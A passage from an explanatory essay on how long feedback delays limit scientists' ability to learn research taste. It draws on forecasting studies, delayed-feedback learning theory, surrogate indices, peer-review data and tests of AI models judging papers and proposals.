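Sterman's players lived through 72 simulated years in a single session, with every earlier decision fresh in their minds or available on a graph. Real delays give people more time to think and ask for advice, but also more time to forget, change jobs and become attached to a belief. Repenning and Sterman saw errors similar to the players' in a real manufacturing company. Managers who pressed workers to produce more got higher output immediately, because the workers cut back on maintenance. When the machines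 broke down later, the managers didn't connect the breakdowns with the pressure and came to believe that their workers were lazy.

People can also learn without waiting for their own outcomes. Researchers identified the neonatal nurses' clues and turned them into a training program, so new nurses no longer had to discover each clue from sick babies. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor (1989) reviewed experiments on prediction and found that explaining how the clues relate to the outcome usually helps people more than telling them only the outcome.

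This weakens the premise that people improve their taste mainly by seeing outcomes, at least if the outcomes have to be their own. A student can learn in an afternoon why her supervisor's last three projects failed. But someone had to see enough sick babies to learn the clues before anyone could teach them. If experienced scientists have never had clear feedback on their choice of problems, they may pass on their mistakes just as efficiently.

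### Do experienced scientists predict better?

Researchers have tested scientists' judgement most directly by asking them to forecast experimental results. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid people to press two keys alternately for ten minutes under various incentive schemes. They then asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work under fifteen of the schemes. Professors were no more accurate than more junior academics, and experts with more citations or more experience with similar experiments did no better than the rest. The experts made smaller errors than non-experts, but were no better at ranking the schemes from best to worst.

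The evidence from cancer researchers is more mixed. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked them how likely replications of well-known laboratory studies were to find a statistically significant effect again. Their average estimate was 75%, but none of the five replications with results at the time succeeded. Researchers with stronger citation records were more accurate, while those who knew the specific topic best were less accurate. The citation finding supports the value of experience, but more able researchers also tend to be cited more. Five replications is also a small sample, and because all five failed, anyone who was generally pessimistic would have looked skilled.

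Luo and colleagues (2024) showed 171 neuroscience experts two versions of a paper's abstract, one with the real results and one with altered results. The experts picked the real one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose only to 66% on the fifth of answers for which they claimed the most expertise.

Even people with no training in a field can often predict better than chance whether a finding will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) gave laypeople plain descriptions of 27 social science findings, and their predictions were right 59% of the time. Researchers who traded bets on such repetitions did better, with market prices correctly predicting the result for 73% of 103 findings (Gordon and colleagues, 2021). But a market combines many opinions, which cancels out individual errors. In DellaVigna and Pope's study,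 the experts' average forecast was more accurate than the forecasts of 96% of the individual experts.

Scientific training therefore seems to improve forecasts somewhat, but these tests detect little benefit from further years of experience. Most of the forecasts concern psychology and economics, and human behavior may be less regular than battery chemistry. The forecasters also didn't choose the questions, and the answers were available within months or a few years. Testing judgement about which questions are worth asking would require collecting forecasts from junior and senior scientists now and scoring them in ten years or more.

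## How many learning loops fit into a career

A scientist who has to wait ten years for each verdict on her work will still see most of them before she retires. The delay mainly limits her chances to correct her judgement, see how the correction worked out, and correct it again.

### Outcomes and revision rounds

Let T be the length of a career, d the length of a project and L the verdict lag, all in years, and let k be the number of projects a researcher runs at the same time. She finishes k/d projects a year. She learns the verdict on each project that she finishes at least L years before the end of her career, so

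outcomes seen ≈ k(T − L)/d

A revision round can't start until the previous round's verdict is in, so each one takes the length of a project plus the verdict lag:

revision rounds ≈ T/(d + L)

The first formula subtracts the lag from the career only once, while the second adds it to every round. Running more projects at once produces more outcomes but no more rounds.

Ravi, an invented colleague of Ines's, works for forty years, always has two projects under way, and finishes each in two years.

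| Verdict lag | Outcomes seen | Revision rounds | Projects chosen before the first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 years | 36 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 years | 30 | 3 | 12 |

The table counts whole projects, which Ravi starts in pairs, so its middle row differs slightly from the formulas. With a ten-year lag, he loses a quarter of his outcomes but 17 of his 20 revision rounds.

Ravi picks two new projects every other year, using whatever he knows by then, without waiting for verdicts on earlier ones. The lag does the most harm to the choices he makes before his first verdict arrives, and there are about k(d + L)/d of them. With a ten-year lag, that is 12 of his 40 projects. After that, two verdicts arrive every two years, and by year 30 he knows how 20 of his projects turned out. Without the lag, he would know about 30.

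The number of rounds still matters when one lesson has to come before another. Suppose Ravi learns from his first projects that manufacturers ignored his materials because they cost too much, so he starts checking costs. He then learns from the next projects that his cheap materials went unused too, because factories would have had to replace their machines. He couldn't have learned this from the first projects, which had already failed on cost. With a ten-year lag, he has time for about three such rounds, however many projects he runs in each.

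### What delay costs in theory

*Online learning* is the branch of machine learning that studies learners who make a series of choices and adjust as results come in. Its usual measure of failure is *regret*, the total reward that the best single strategy would have earned minus what the learner earned. Suppose one way of choosing projects gives Ravi a hit 20% of the time and another does so 10% of the time. Over forty projects, the better strategy would produce eight hits on average. If he splits his projects equally between the two, he can expect six, so his expected regret is two hits.

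In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) worked out how much delay adds to regret in two kinds of environment. In a *stochastic* environment, results are random but each strategy's chance of success stays the same. In an *adversarial* environment, results needn't follow any pattern, so a learning method has to work even on the worst possible sequence.

In a stochastic environment, delay adds a fixed cost. With two strategies, the limit is

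regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Δ × G

Here Δ is the difference between the two hit rates, and G is the expected maximum number of results from the worse strategy that the learner is waiting for at any one time. With a ten-year lag, Ravi is never waiting for more than 11 verdicts when he makes a choice, so he loses at most 0.1 × 11, or 1.1, hits to the delay, however long he works.

The loss from delay stays fixed because the order of the results doesn't matter when the chances are constant. A result from year 2 is as good a sample of a strategy as one from year 30. Joulani and colleagues therefore keep a queue of results for each strategy and feed them to an ordinary learning method whenever it needs one. If the queue is empty, the learner has to repeat the same strategy until a result comes in, and these repeats cause the loss.

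For adversarial environments, they run several copies of the learning method side by side. Each copy makes a choice, waits for the result, and only then chooses again. Ravi would need 12 copies, and each would make three or four of his forty choices. That is 40/12, the same as his number of revision rounds. If f(n) is the most regret the method can have over n choices without delay, the limit with delay is

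(G + 1) × f(n/(G + 1))

where G now counts the missing results from all strategies together. Typically f grows roughly as the square root of n. Delay then multiplies the limit by √(G + 1), which is about 3.5 for Ravi.

These formulas give upper limits, so delay could do less harm than they suggest. Joulani and colleagues gave matching lower limits only for learners who also find out how their rejected options would have done, which scientists rarely do.

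Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, found that regret for such learners grows roughly as √(K + D), where K is the number of rounds of play and D is the total delay. If every result is equally late, delay again multiplies the regret. But if only one result in forty rounds is late, and it is late by forty rounds, the square root rises only from 6.3 to 8.9. By this measure, a rare sleeping beauty harms learning much less than a long lag on every project.

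For someone in Ravi's position, noise is a bigger obstacle than delay. Joulani and colleagues also give an upper limit on regret for UCB1, a standard method that favors strategies that look promising or that the learner has seldom tried. At Ravi's hit rates, that limit is about 295 hits with no delay. He can't lose more than four, so the limit is useless to him. As with Ines's two strategies, one career is too short for a reliable comparison, even with instant verdicts.

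### How many rounds are enough?

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, studied learners who must choose in batches and see a batch's results only when it ends, as in some clinical trials. In a stochastic environment with M batches and n choices, the worst-case regret of the best method grows roughly as n to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). The table applies this to forty choices. It leaves out constants and slowly growing factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

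| Batches | Power of n | Value for 40 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 8.2 |
| 8 | about 0.502 | 6.4 |
| No limit | 1/2 | 6.3 |

A second batch helps a great deal because it is the learner's first chance to use earlier results. Batches after the third add little. Gao and colleagues proved that the number of batches a learner needs to do about as well as one with no limit grows only as log log n, where n is the number of choices the learner makes. For forty choices log log n is 1.3, and for a million it is 2.6, though the number of batches needed also depends on an unknown constant multiplier. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) finds the same threshold in a broader class of problems, where the learner doesn't know beforehand how clearly the best option stands out.

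To achieve this, the learner tries every strategy equally often in the first batch, drops any that did clearly worse, repeats this with the remaining strategies, and uses the best one for the whole last batch. For forty projects in three batches, the rule for sizing batches gives roughly 8, 16 and 16. Because of his ten-year lag, Ravi has to choose his first 12 projects without feedback, which isn't far from the 8 he would choose that way under this rule.

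Three revision rounds would be nearly as good as twenty if choosing research were like this. But the learner in these models starts with a complete list of strategies, whereas Ravi thought of asking about factory machines only after his cheap materials had gone unused. Another assumption in the models is that a strategy that worked in the first batch will work as well in the last.

### When lessons age

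That last assumption often fails in research, because fields change while scientists wait for their verdicts. Wan, Yao and Song (2023), in *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization*, studied delayed learning when the best choice keeps moving. They compared the learner with a sequence of choices that can change over time, instead of with one fixed strategy. When the learner gets full, though late, information about how to improve each choice, their limit on regret grows as

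√(average delay × n × (P + 1))

where P is the total distance that the sequence moves. Quadrupling the delay doubles this limit, and so does quadrupling P + 1. Doing both quadruples it, so delay costs more in a field that changes a lot. The result applies to gradual adjustments, such as how to divide one's time, and not directly to picking projects from a list.

As a rough calculation, suppose a lesson loses half its value every five years after the choice it is about. At the end of forty years without a verdict lag, all of Ravi's outcomes together are worth about as much as six fresh ones. With a ten-year lag, they are worth only one and a half. In a stable field the lag mainly harmed his early choices, but when lessons lose value, it leaves him with a quarter of the useful experience he would otherwise have, for as long as he works. The five years are an assumption, and lessons surely age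 at different rates. The habit of checking costs may stay useful for a whole career, while a sense of which material is about to become important may be out of date within a few years.

Machine learning changed unusually fast after December 2012, when researchers presented AlexNet, a neural network that recognized images much better than earlier systems. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. They scored each researcher's new papers from 0 to 100 for similarity to that person's earlier ones, and ranked the papers by citations against others from the same conference and year.

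Before the change, researchers who stayed close to their earlier work were cited about as much as the rest. Afterward, researchers whose work was ten points more similar to their earlier work ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations but published about 0.28 more papers a year. The researchers who had been publishing the most tended to change the least.

The penalty for staying was close to zero for papers from 2013 to 2015 and grew to about 2.8 percentile points by 2022. A researcher reviewing her papers from the first three years would have seen no reason to change direction, even if she had waited for all their citations. By the time citations to her later papers revealed the penalty, the field had moved further away from her work.

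The evidence that staying caused the loss is at most suggestive. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the more persistent ones ranked about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The declining popularity of older topics also explains about a fifth of the penalty in the main analysis.

Researchers' work also usually has less impact when they move away from what they did before. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared the sources cited in researchers' new papers and patents with those cited in their earlier work. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. This *pivot penalty* appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades. It also appeared when an outside event such as the COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers to a new topic, so it probably isn't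 only because people tend to move when their work is going badly. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2018) found that physicists with more citations per paper switched topics less often at every career stage.

These findings and those from machine learning can both be true. In most moves, a researcher goes somewhere her experience is worth less, but after 2012 many machine-learning researchers were moving in the same direction as their whole field, and their old expertise was losing value anyway. Bao and colleagues' data also include only papers the conferences accepted, so they would miss many failed attempts to move.

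The pivot penalty is some evidence that taste doesn't carry over fully from one topic to another, but it may have other causes. Researchers who move also leave behind techniques, equipment and colleagues, and their new field may be wary of them. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty even in admissions to doctoral programs. Applicants who made an average-sized change of field were 0.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted, against a baseline of 15%. Having a recommender from the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty, although this could be chance. The applicants had yet to do their doctoral research, so the penalty must come from what admissions committees expected of them. Some of the pivot penalty among established scientists may likewise have little to do with their judgement.

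A late verdict is hard to use in a changing field. If Ravi stays on the same topic for twelve years, the verdict will still apply to his work, but the field may have lost interest in the topic. If he has moved on, he has to work out which parts of the lesson apply to his new topic.

### Putting in real numbers

Most researchers' publishing careers are much shorter than forty years. Huang, Gates and colleagues (2019) reconstructed the careers of 1.5 million authors who stopped publishing between 1955 and 2010 (*Historical comparison of gender inequality in scientific careers across countries and disciplines*). On average, men's first and last papers were 11.0 years apart, and women's were 9.3 years apart. Kwiek and Szymula (2024) tracked about 143,000 scientists who began publishing in 2000 (*Quantifying attrition in science*). Around a third had stopped within five years and half within ten.

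Some of these people continued doing research in companies, and many others probably left before choosing a problem of their own. The averages therefore understate how long people who choose research problems keep doing so. Still, a scientist with Ravi's projects and a ten-year lag would not see a verdict on any of them in eleven years.

Even a long career includes years in which a scientist has little say over her topic. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* (Horlings and Gurney, 2012) mapped the publications of 43 physicists. As doctoral students, they worked in one area that often had no connection with their later research. As postdocs, they entered several areas and dropped the ones that yielded little, and as professors they had much more stable portfolios. If this is typical, scientists do much of their exploring before they get any slow feedback on their work.

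Ravi's two projects at a time are probably too few for the head of a laboratory. *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* surveyed principal investigators, the scientists who lead research projects. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, those outside COVID research normally started about three new projects a year, but only two in 2020. Someone who starts three two-year projects a year has six under way at once. With a ten-year lag, she would see 90 outcomes in forty years, three times as many as Ravi, but she would still complete only three revision rounds, as she would with a thousand projects, whether people or AI agents ran them.

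Choosing a project is also a smaller decision than choosing a research direction. Zeng and colleagues grouped the papers of 3,420 prolific physicists by shared references and found that a physicist typically had only three or four major topics. If Ravi spread four topics over forty years, two at a time, each would last twenty years. With a ten-year lag, he would get a final verdict on two of them and complete one revision round. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because he can tell from the first papers on a topic how it is going long before he leaves it. But most scientists choose a major direction only a few times, however many papers they write.

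The next table compares three researchers over a forty-year career and over the eleven years that Huang and colleagues found for men.

| Researcher | Projects at once | Project length | Verdict lag | Outcomes and rounds in 40 years | Outcomes and rounds in 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | 2 | 6 months | 2 years | 152 and 16 | 36 and 4 |
| Ines | 1 | 18 months | 5 years | 23 and 6 | 4 and 1 |
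| Drug developer | 2 | 2.6 years | 12 years | 20 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

Only the drug developer's project length and verdict lag are measured. Both are the figures given earlier for clinical medicine, and the lag covers only successes. The machine-learning researcher's project length and lag are estimates. The numbers of parallel projects, the forty years and all the figures for Ines are assumptions.

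The machine-learning researcher sees more than seven times as many outcomes as the drug developer, but her lessons probably lose their value faster. If they lose half of it every three years, her outcomes after forty years are worth about as much as ten new ones. If the drug developer's lessons take twenty years to lose half their value, the drug developer's outcomes are worth about as much as eight new ones. Nobody has measured these rates, and different ones would change the comparison considerably. Still, a fast field may improve a researcher's judgement much less than her number of finished projects suggests.

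Halving the drug developer's wait for a verdict would give her two more rounds of revision in forty years, while halving the length of her projects would give her only one more.

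## Early signals used in place of the final outcome

Researchers rarely wait for final outcomes before drawing lessons. They show ideas to colleagues, read reviews and watch how a paper does in its first two years. An *early signal* is a quicker measure like these, used in place of the final outcome. Suppose Ines learned from reviewers' opinions, which reach her about six months after she finishes a project. Each of her learning loops would take two years instead of six and a half, so in forty years she could complete twenty revision rounds instead of six. Early signals are therefore the main reply to the claim that delay limits what a person can learn about choosing research. The reply succeeds only if she learns from the early signal what she would have learned from the final outcome.

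### More feedback of lower quality

In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah suggests that researchers write down a list of ideas, ask a mentor they respect to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ideas they and the mentor still disagree about after some thought. He also suggests that researchers notice when someone else tries an idea they have had, and compare the result with what they expected. The second exercise partly avoids the problem of selective labels, because it provides real outcomes for ideas the researcher never tried. These ideas are still a selected group, since other people also try only the ideas they like.

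A student can learn more from a mentor by predicting the mentor's answer before asking a question. When she is wrong, she can ask what the mentor noticed that she missed, then repeat the reasoning in her own words to check that she understood it. She can also practise by guessing the results of published papers before reading them, although journals publish few failures. In her own work, she can record her predictions and, early in her career, choose projects that give partial results within weeks over ambitious ones that give none for a year.

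Olah expects such feedback to be worse than the feedback from carrying out an idea, but hopes to get orders of magnitude more of it. Suppose a mentor's ratings correlate at r with how good the ideas turn out to be, and the rest of their variation is random error. A researcher then needs 1/r² times as many ratings as outcomes to tell which of two ways of choosing ideas is better. If r is 0.3, about eleven ratings are as informative as one outcome, and a hundred ratings are as informative as about nine. A patient mentor could rate a hundred ideas in a few afternoons, while Ines would wait more than eighteen years for nine outcomes.

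That calculation fails if the mentor's errors aren't random. A mentor who consistently undervalues cheap, practical ideas will keep doing so, and more ratings will only make the student surer of the mentor's opinion. Asking a second mentor helps if the two don't share the same bias. But Olah warns that a researcher's collaborators and adviser strongly influence her taste, so mentors who work together may well have the same bias.

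Olah quotes the machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy, who says he made most of his mistakes when he listened to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his good work began with ideas everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, because researchers who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be around to give advice.

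### When an early measure can replace the outcome

Cancer researchers often judge a treatment by the size of the tumor, because comparing survival would take years. Economists have the same problem with job training, which is supposed to improve a whole career. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025; working paper 2019) shows when several early measures together can replace a late outcome.

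The method combines two sets of records. One comes from an experiment and shows who received the training and how they did early on, but not how they did in the end. The other is older and shows early measures and final outcomes, but not who was trained. The calculation has three steps:

1. In the older records, find the average final outcome for people with each combination of early measures. This average is the *surrogate index*, μ(s) = E[Y | S = s], where S stands for the early measures and Y for the final outcome.
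2. Work out the index for everybody in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average index of the untrained people from that of the trained people. The difference estimates the effect of the training on the final outcome.

The estimate of the training's effect on the final outcome is right only if three conditions hold. First, the training must have been as good as randomly assigned, or the analyst must adjust for whatever influenced who received it. Second, the training must affect the final outcome only through the early measures, a condition called *surrogacy*. If two people have the same early measures, the forecast for them should be the same even if only one was trained. Third, the early measures must predict the final outcome in the experiment just as they did in the older records, which is called *comparability*.

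Athey and colleagues tested the method on nine years of data from a Californian training program. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and learned the link between early and late outcomes from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Records of employment, earnings and welfare payments from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the nine-year effect on employment in Riverside. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the real nine-year outcomes, equivalent to having 2.4 times as many participants.

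A forecast can be more precise than the real outcome because nine years of a person's life include a lot of luck unrelated to training, which the index averages out. The same could be true in research. Whether a manufacturer adopts Ines's additive depends partly on the price of lithium, which has little to do with whether she chose well. If she had early measures that met the surrogacy condition, she would learn more from them than from the adoption itself, and years sooner.

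Researchers can't use the two sets of records to check whether the condition holds, because neither set contains both the training and the final outcome. Someone has to wait for the final outcomes at least once to check. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of early measures that have matched long-term results in several studies. A similar library for research projects could let younger scientists use early measures that older scientists had already checked against final outcomes, so the younger scientists would have to wait less.

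### How a good predictor teaches the wrong lesson

Suppose a field has records of 200 papers, half on fashionable topics and half on neglected ones. Of the 80 papers with many citations in their first two years, 30% are still in use after fifteen years, compared with 12% of the other 120. Early citations therefore look like a useful signal.

Ines wants to know whether to choose a fashionable topic or a neglected one. In the full records, papers on neglected topics last more often. From early citations alone, she would forecast the opposite, with 23% of the fashionable papers and 15% of the neglected ones lasting, because 60% of papers on fashionable topics get many early citations and only 20% of papers on neglected topics do.

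| | Fashionable topics | Neglected topics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with many early citations | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, still in use after 15 years | 12 (20%) | 12 (60%) |
| Papers with few early citations | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, still in use after 15 years | 2 (5%) | 12 (15%) |
| All papers still in use after 15 years | 14% | 24% |
| Forecast from early citations alone | 23% | 15% |

Within each kind of topic, a paper with many early citations is four times as likely to last, so early citations are useful for comparing papers on similar topics. They are a poor guide for choosing between topics, because papers on fashionable topics gain early citations simply from having more people to cite them. The choice of topic also affects a paper's future in ways that early citations don't reflect, which violates the surrogacy condition. Ines would learn to choose fashionable topics, and a larger sample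 would only make her more confident in that choice. Two-year citation counts for real papers are similarly misleading when novel papers start behind conventional ones but later overtake them.

In one form of the *surrogate paradox*, as defined in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), a treatment improves an early measure, and improving that measure improves the final outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen even when the measure and the outcome are strongly correlated. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives an example from subscription services. A change might greatly increase use among loyal customers while slightly reducing it among those about to cancel. Average use would rise, but the company would lose subscribers.

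Adding a second early measure often helps. Athey and colleagues describe a company that judges advertisements by clicks, because clicks have predicted purchases in the past. A misleading headline attracts clicks from people who don't want the product, but those people soon leave the site. The company is therefore less likely to be misled if it also measures how long visitors stay. Ines might likewise count early citations from outside the topic.

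How someone uses the early data matters too. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates of a policy's effect on revenue from a surrogate index soon matched those from the real eighteen-month figures. Maximizing revenue over the first one to six months, however, did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing. A researcher makes the equivalent mistake when she aims for early citations instead of asking what early citations have predicted for projects like hers.

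Trading quality for speed can be worthwhile when the index is good. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examines Netflix experiments that compare two versions of a service, and concludes that the benefit of running more, shorter tests probably outweighs the loss in reliability. But Netflix can check its index against the long-term results of many similar experiments, while a scientist has far fewer finished projects, and they vary much more.

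### Do experts agree?

A mentor's rating is one expert's opinion, so it helps to know how often another expert would agree. In *TASTE*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship program, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to judge 135 research proposals. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests don't cover. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

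The team measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Before discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for preferences held with strong confidence, which made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. Across all levels of confidence, agreement after discussion was 49%, so discussion alone had no visible effect. Baig and colleagues attribute the increase to discussion and the confidence filter together.

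For the final test, the team kept pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. Often no researcher in the other discussion pair had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. These pairs were easy cases because of the wide gap in scores, so a student who brings her mentor two ideas of similar quality should expect agreement closer to 53%.

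The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only about four of the other 18. On those 18, models seem to have given too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question. The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair, because the researchers had talked to each other and the models had not. When a reader of *TASTE* pointed this out, one of the team agreed it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

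All of these percentages measure agreement. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the study can't show whether the preferred ones would have succeeded. Researchers who shared a false belief about which techniques work would agree and all be wrong. The recorded discussions suggest how much this matters. Of the disagreements, 17% came from misreading a proposal, which conversation can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and only research can settle those.

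### When experts agree and are wrong

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* asked language processing researchers to predict which idea in each of 45 pairs had done better in experiments. Five people judged each pair, and on average they sided with the majority 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The majority was right about 48.9% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could still be around 60%, but their agreement was clearly a poor guide to it.

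In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested expert ratings of research ideas by having researchers carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned 43 ideas, 24 from an AI system and 19 from human experts, to researchers who spent about a hundred hours on each. Experts had already rated the ideas, and expert reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. On a ten-point scale, the average overall score fell from 5.4 to 3.4 for the AI ideas and from 4.6 to 4.0 for the human ideas. The much larger fall for the AI ideas is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the human ideas' higher final score could be.

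Anyone who learned from the first ratings would have learned to imitate the AI system. Something about its ideas impressed the raters without making the projects better, just as a fashionable topic brings citations without making a paper last. Across individual ideas, the scores from before and after the projects were carried out were mostly weakly correlated. The later scores are still opinions, though, and they concern short projects on a narrow range of methods for prompting language models, so they can't show which ideas would have mattered in ten years.

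### Peer-review scores and later impact

Reviewers' scores are the early signal with the longest records. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives grant applications a percentile score, where 0 is best. Among more than 130,000 grants it funded between 1980 and 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents, even when applicants had similar track records. The scores therefore reflected more than applicants' past success.

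Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed 102,740 NIH grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. The scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. A randomly chosen grant from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

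The two results are compatible. A 15% difference in average citations is useful to a funder that awards thousands of grants, but it gives an individual applicant very little information. By the earlier rule, a signal that explains 1% of the variation counts as a hundredth of an outcome. Reviewers may be better at rejecting bad applications than at ranking good ones, but rejected applications have no grant results to check this against. If reviewers in Ines's field are no more accurate about good projects, she would mostly learn reviewers' preferences from her 20 revision rounds.

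Authors may be better judges than reviewers, at least of finished work. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked researchers who had submitted several papers to ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, to rank their own papers. Among accepted papers, authors' favorites averaged 27.4 citations over sixteen months and their least favorites 13.8. When the same authors' papers were ranked by final review score instead, the highest-scoring averaged 25.6 and the lowest-scoring 17.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

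This is some evidence that researchers have taste that reviewers can't see. But the researchers ranked their papers after seeing the results, so the rankings don't show that they could have predicted which projects would succeed before starting them. Sixteen months of citations is also an early signal, and it favors topics that become popular quickly.

Review scores are even worse at predicting whether a paper will send its field in a new direction. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compares review scores at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, with a measure of how disruptive each paper became. Among 8,586 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and disruptiveness was practically zero. Rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to be in the most disruptive tenth (10.3% compared with 9.5%). But the papers date only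 from 2017 onwards, so many are too recent for their disruptiveness to have settled.

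## What AI can learn from outcomes already recorded

Ines has to wait six and a half years to learn how her additive fared. A model that trains on papers from 2010 can get this kind of feedback immediately, because the papers' outcomes are already recorded. For each pair of old papers, the model predicts which did better, and training adjusts it based on the recorded outcome. How much research taste it acquires this way depends on what the records contain.

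### A judge trained on citation counts

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes a judge, a language model that learned to pick the more cited of two papers. The team started with 2.1 million papers from 2024 or earlier on the preprint server arXiv. They paired papers from the same narrow field and about the same date, so the judge couldn't succeed just by picking the older paper or the busier field. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs (more than four fifths of them in physics), compared with the 30 outcomes that Ravi, with his ten-year lag, would see in forty years.

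During training, the model reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. It makes eight attempts at each pair. A correct pick earns a reward of 1 and a wrong pick earns 0. The training method then compares each attempt with the whole group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose six of the eight attempts are correct. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training makes reasoning like that in the correct attempts more likely and reasoning like that in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are correct or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the pair.

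The team tested the judge on 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in its training data. These pairs were easier because one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. To score a point, the judge had to pick the right paper twice, once with each paper listed first, so random guessing would score 25%. The team also tested it on 904 pairs from 2025, which were later than the training papers. Model size in the table is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network.

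| Model | Main test | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, before training | 58.1% | 64.7% |
| 4 billion parameters, after training | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| 30 billion parameters, before training | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| 30 billion parameters, after training | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4, without this training | 81.6% | not reported |

The training clearly worked, but the trained judge beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by only eleven pairs in a thousand, which could be chance. In computer science, GPT-5.4 was ahead, 87.5% to 83.5%. GPT-5.4 may have learned what gets cited from its general training, and it may also have memorized which of these papers became well known.

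Some of what the judge learned applies across fields. When the team trained the larger model only on computer science, its accuracy in physics still rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% after training on all fields. On biology papers, which were not in the training data, the fully trained judge's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 70.6%, or nine more correct answers out of 160.

Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the training data doubled, so the last few hundred thousand pairs improved it no more than a much smaller number had earlier. Unlike a person, a model can learn at that rate, as long as the archive is large enough.

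### An earlier test that found no taste

Untrained models failed an earlier test that also used citations. The testers took 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, and ranked them by how quickly they gained citations over fifteen months. They removed the results from each abstract and asked several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, to compare the ideas in pairs. The models predicted the citation ranking about equally badly, whichever prompt the testers used. Longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. Gemini's ranking reached a correlation of about 0.5 with the citation ranking only when it read the full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results.

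This task was much harder than the judge's. All 38 papers were on one topic and had at least 20 citations, so there were no obvious failures and many of the comparisons were close. The models also had no training on past outcomes and usually couldn't see the results. With only 38 papers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.32 to be distinguishable from chance, so the models could have had a modest amount of taste that the test was too small to detect.

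A researcher's own choices look more like this test than like the judge's. Ines needs help choosing among several decent ideas on sodium batteries before there are any results, not telling a future hit from a paper nobody will cite. In the TASTE study, most AI models were near chance at picking the proposals that researchers preferred, which also suggests that choosing among decent ideas is the hard part.

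### Predicting a level of impact

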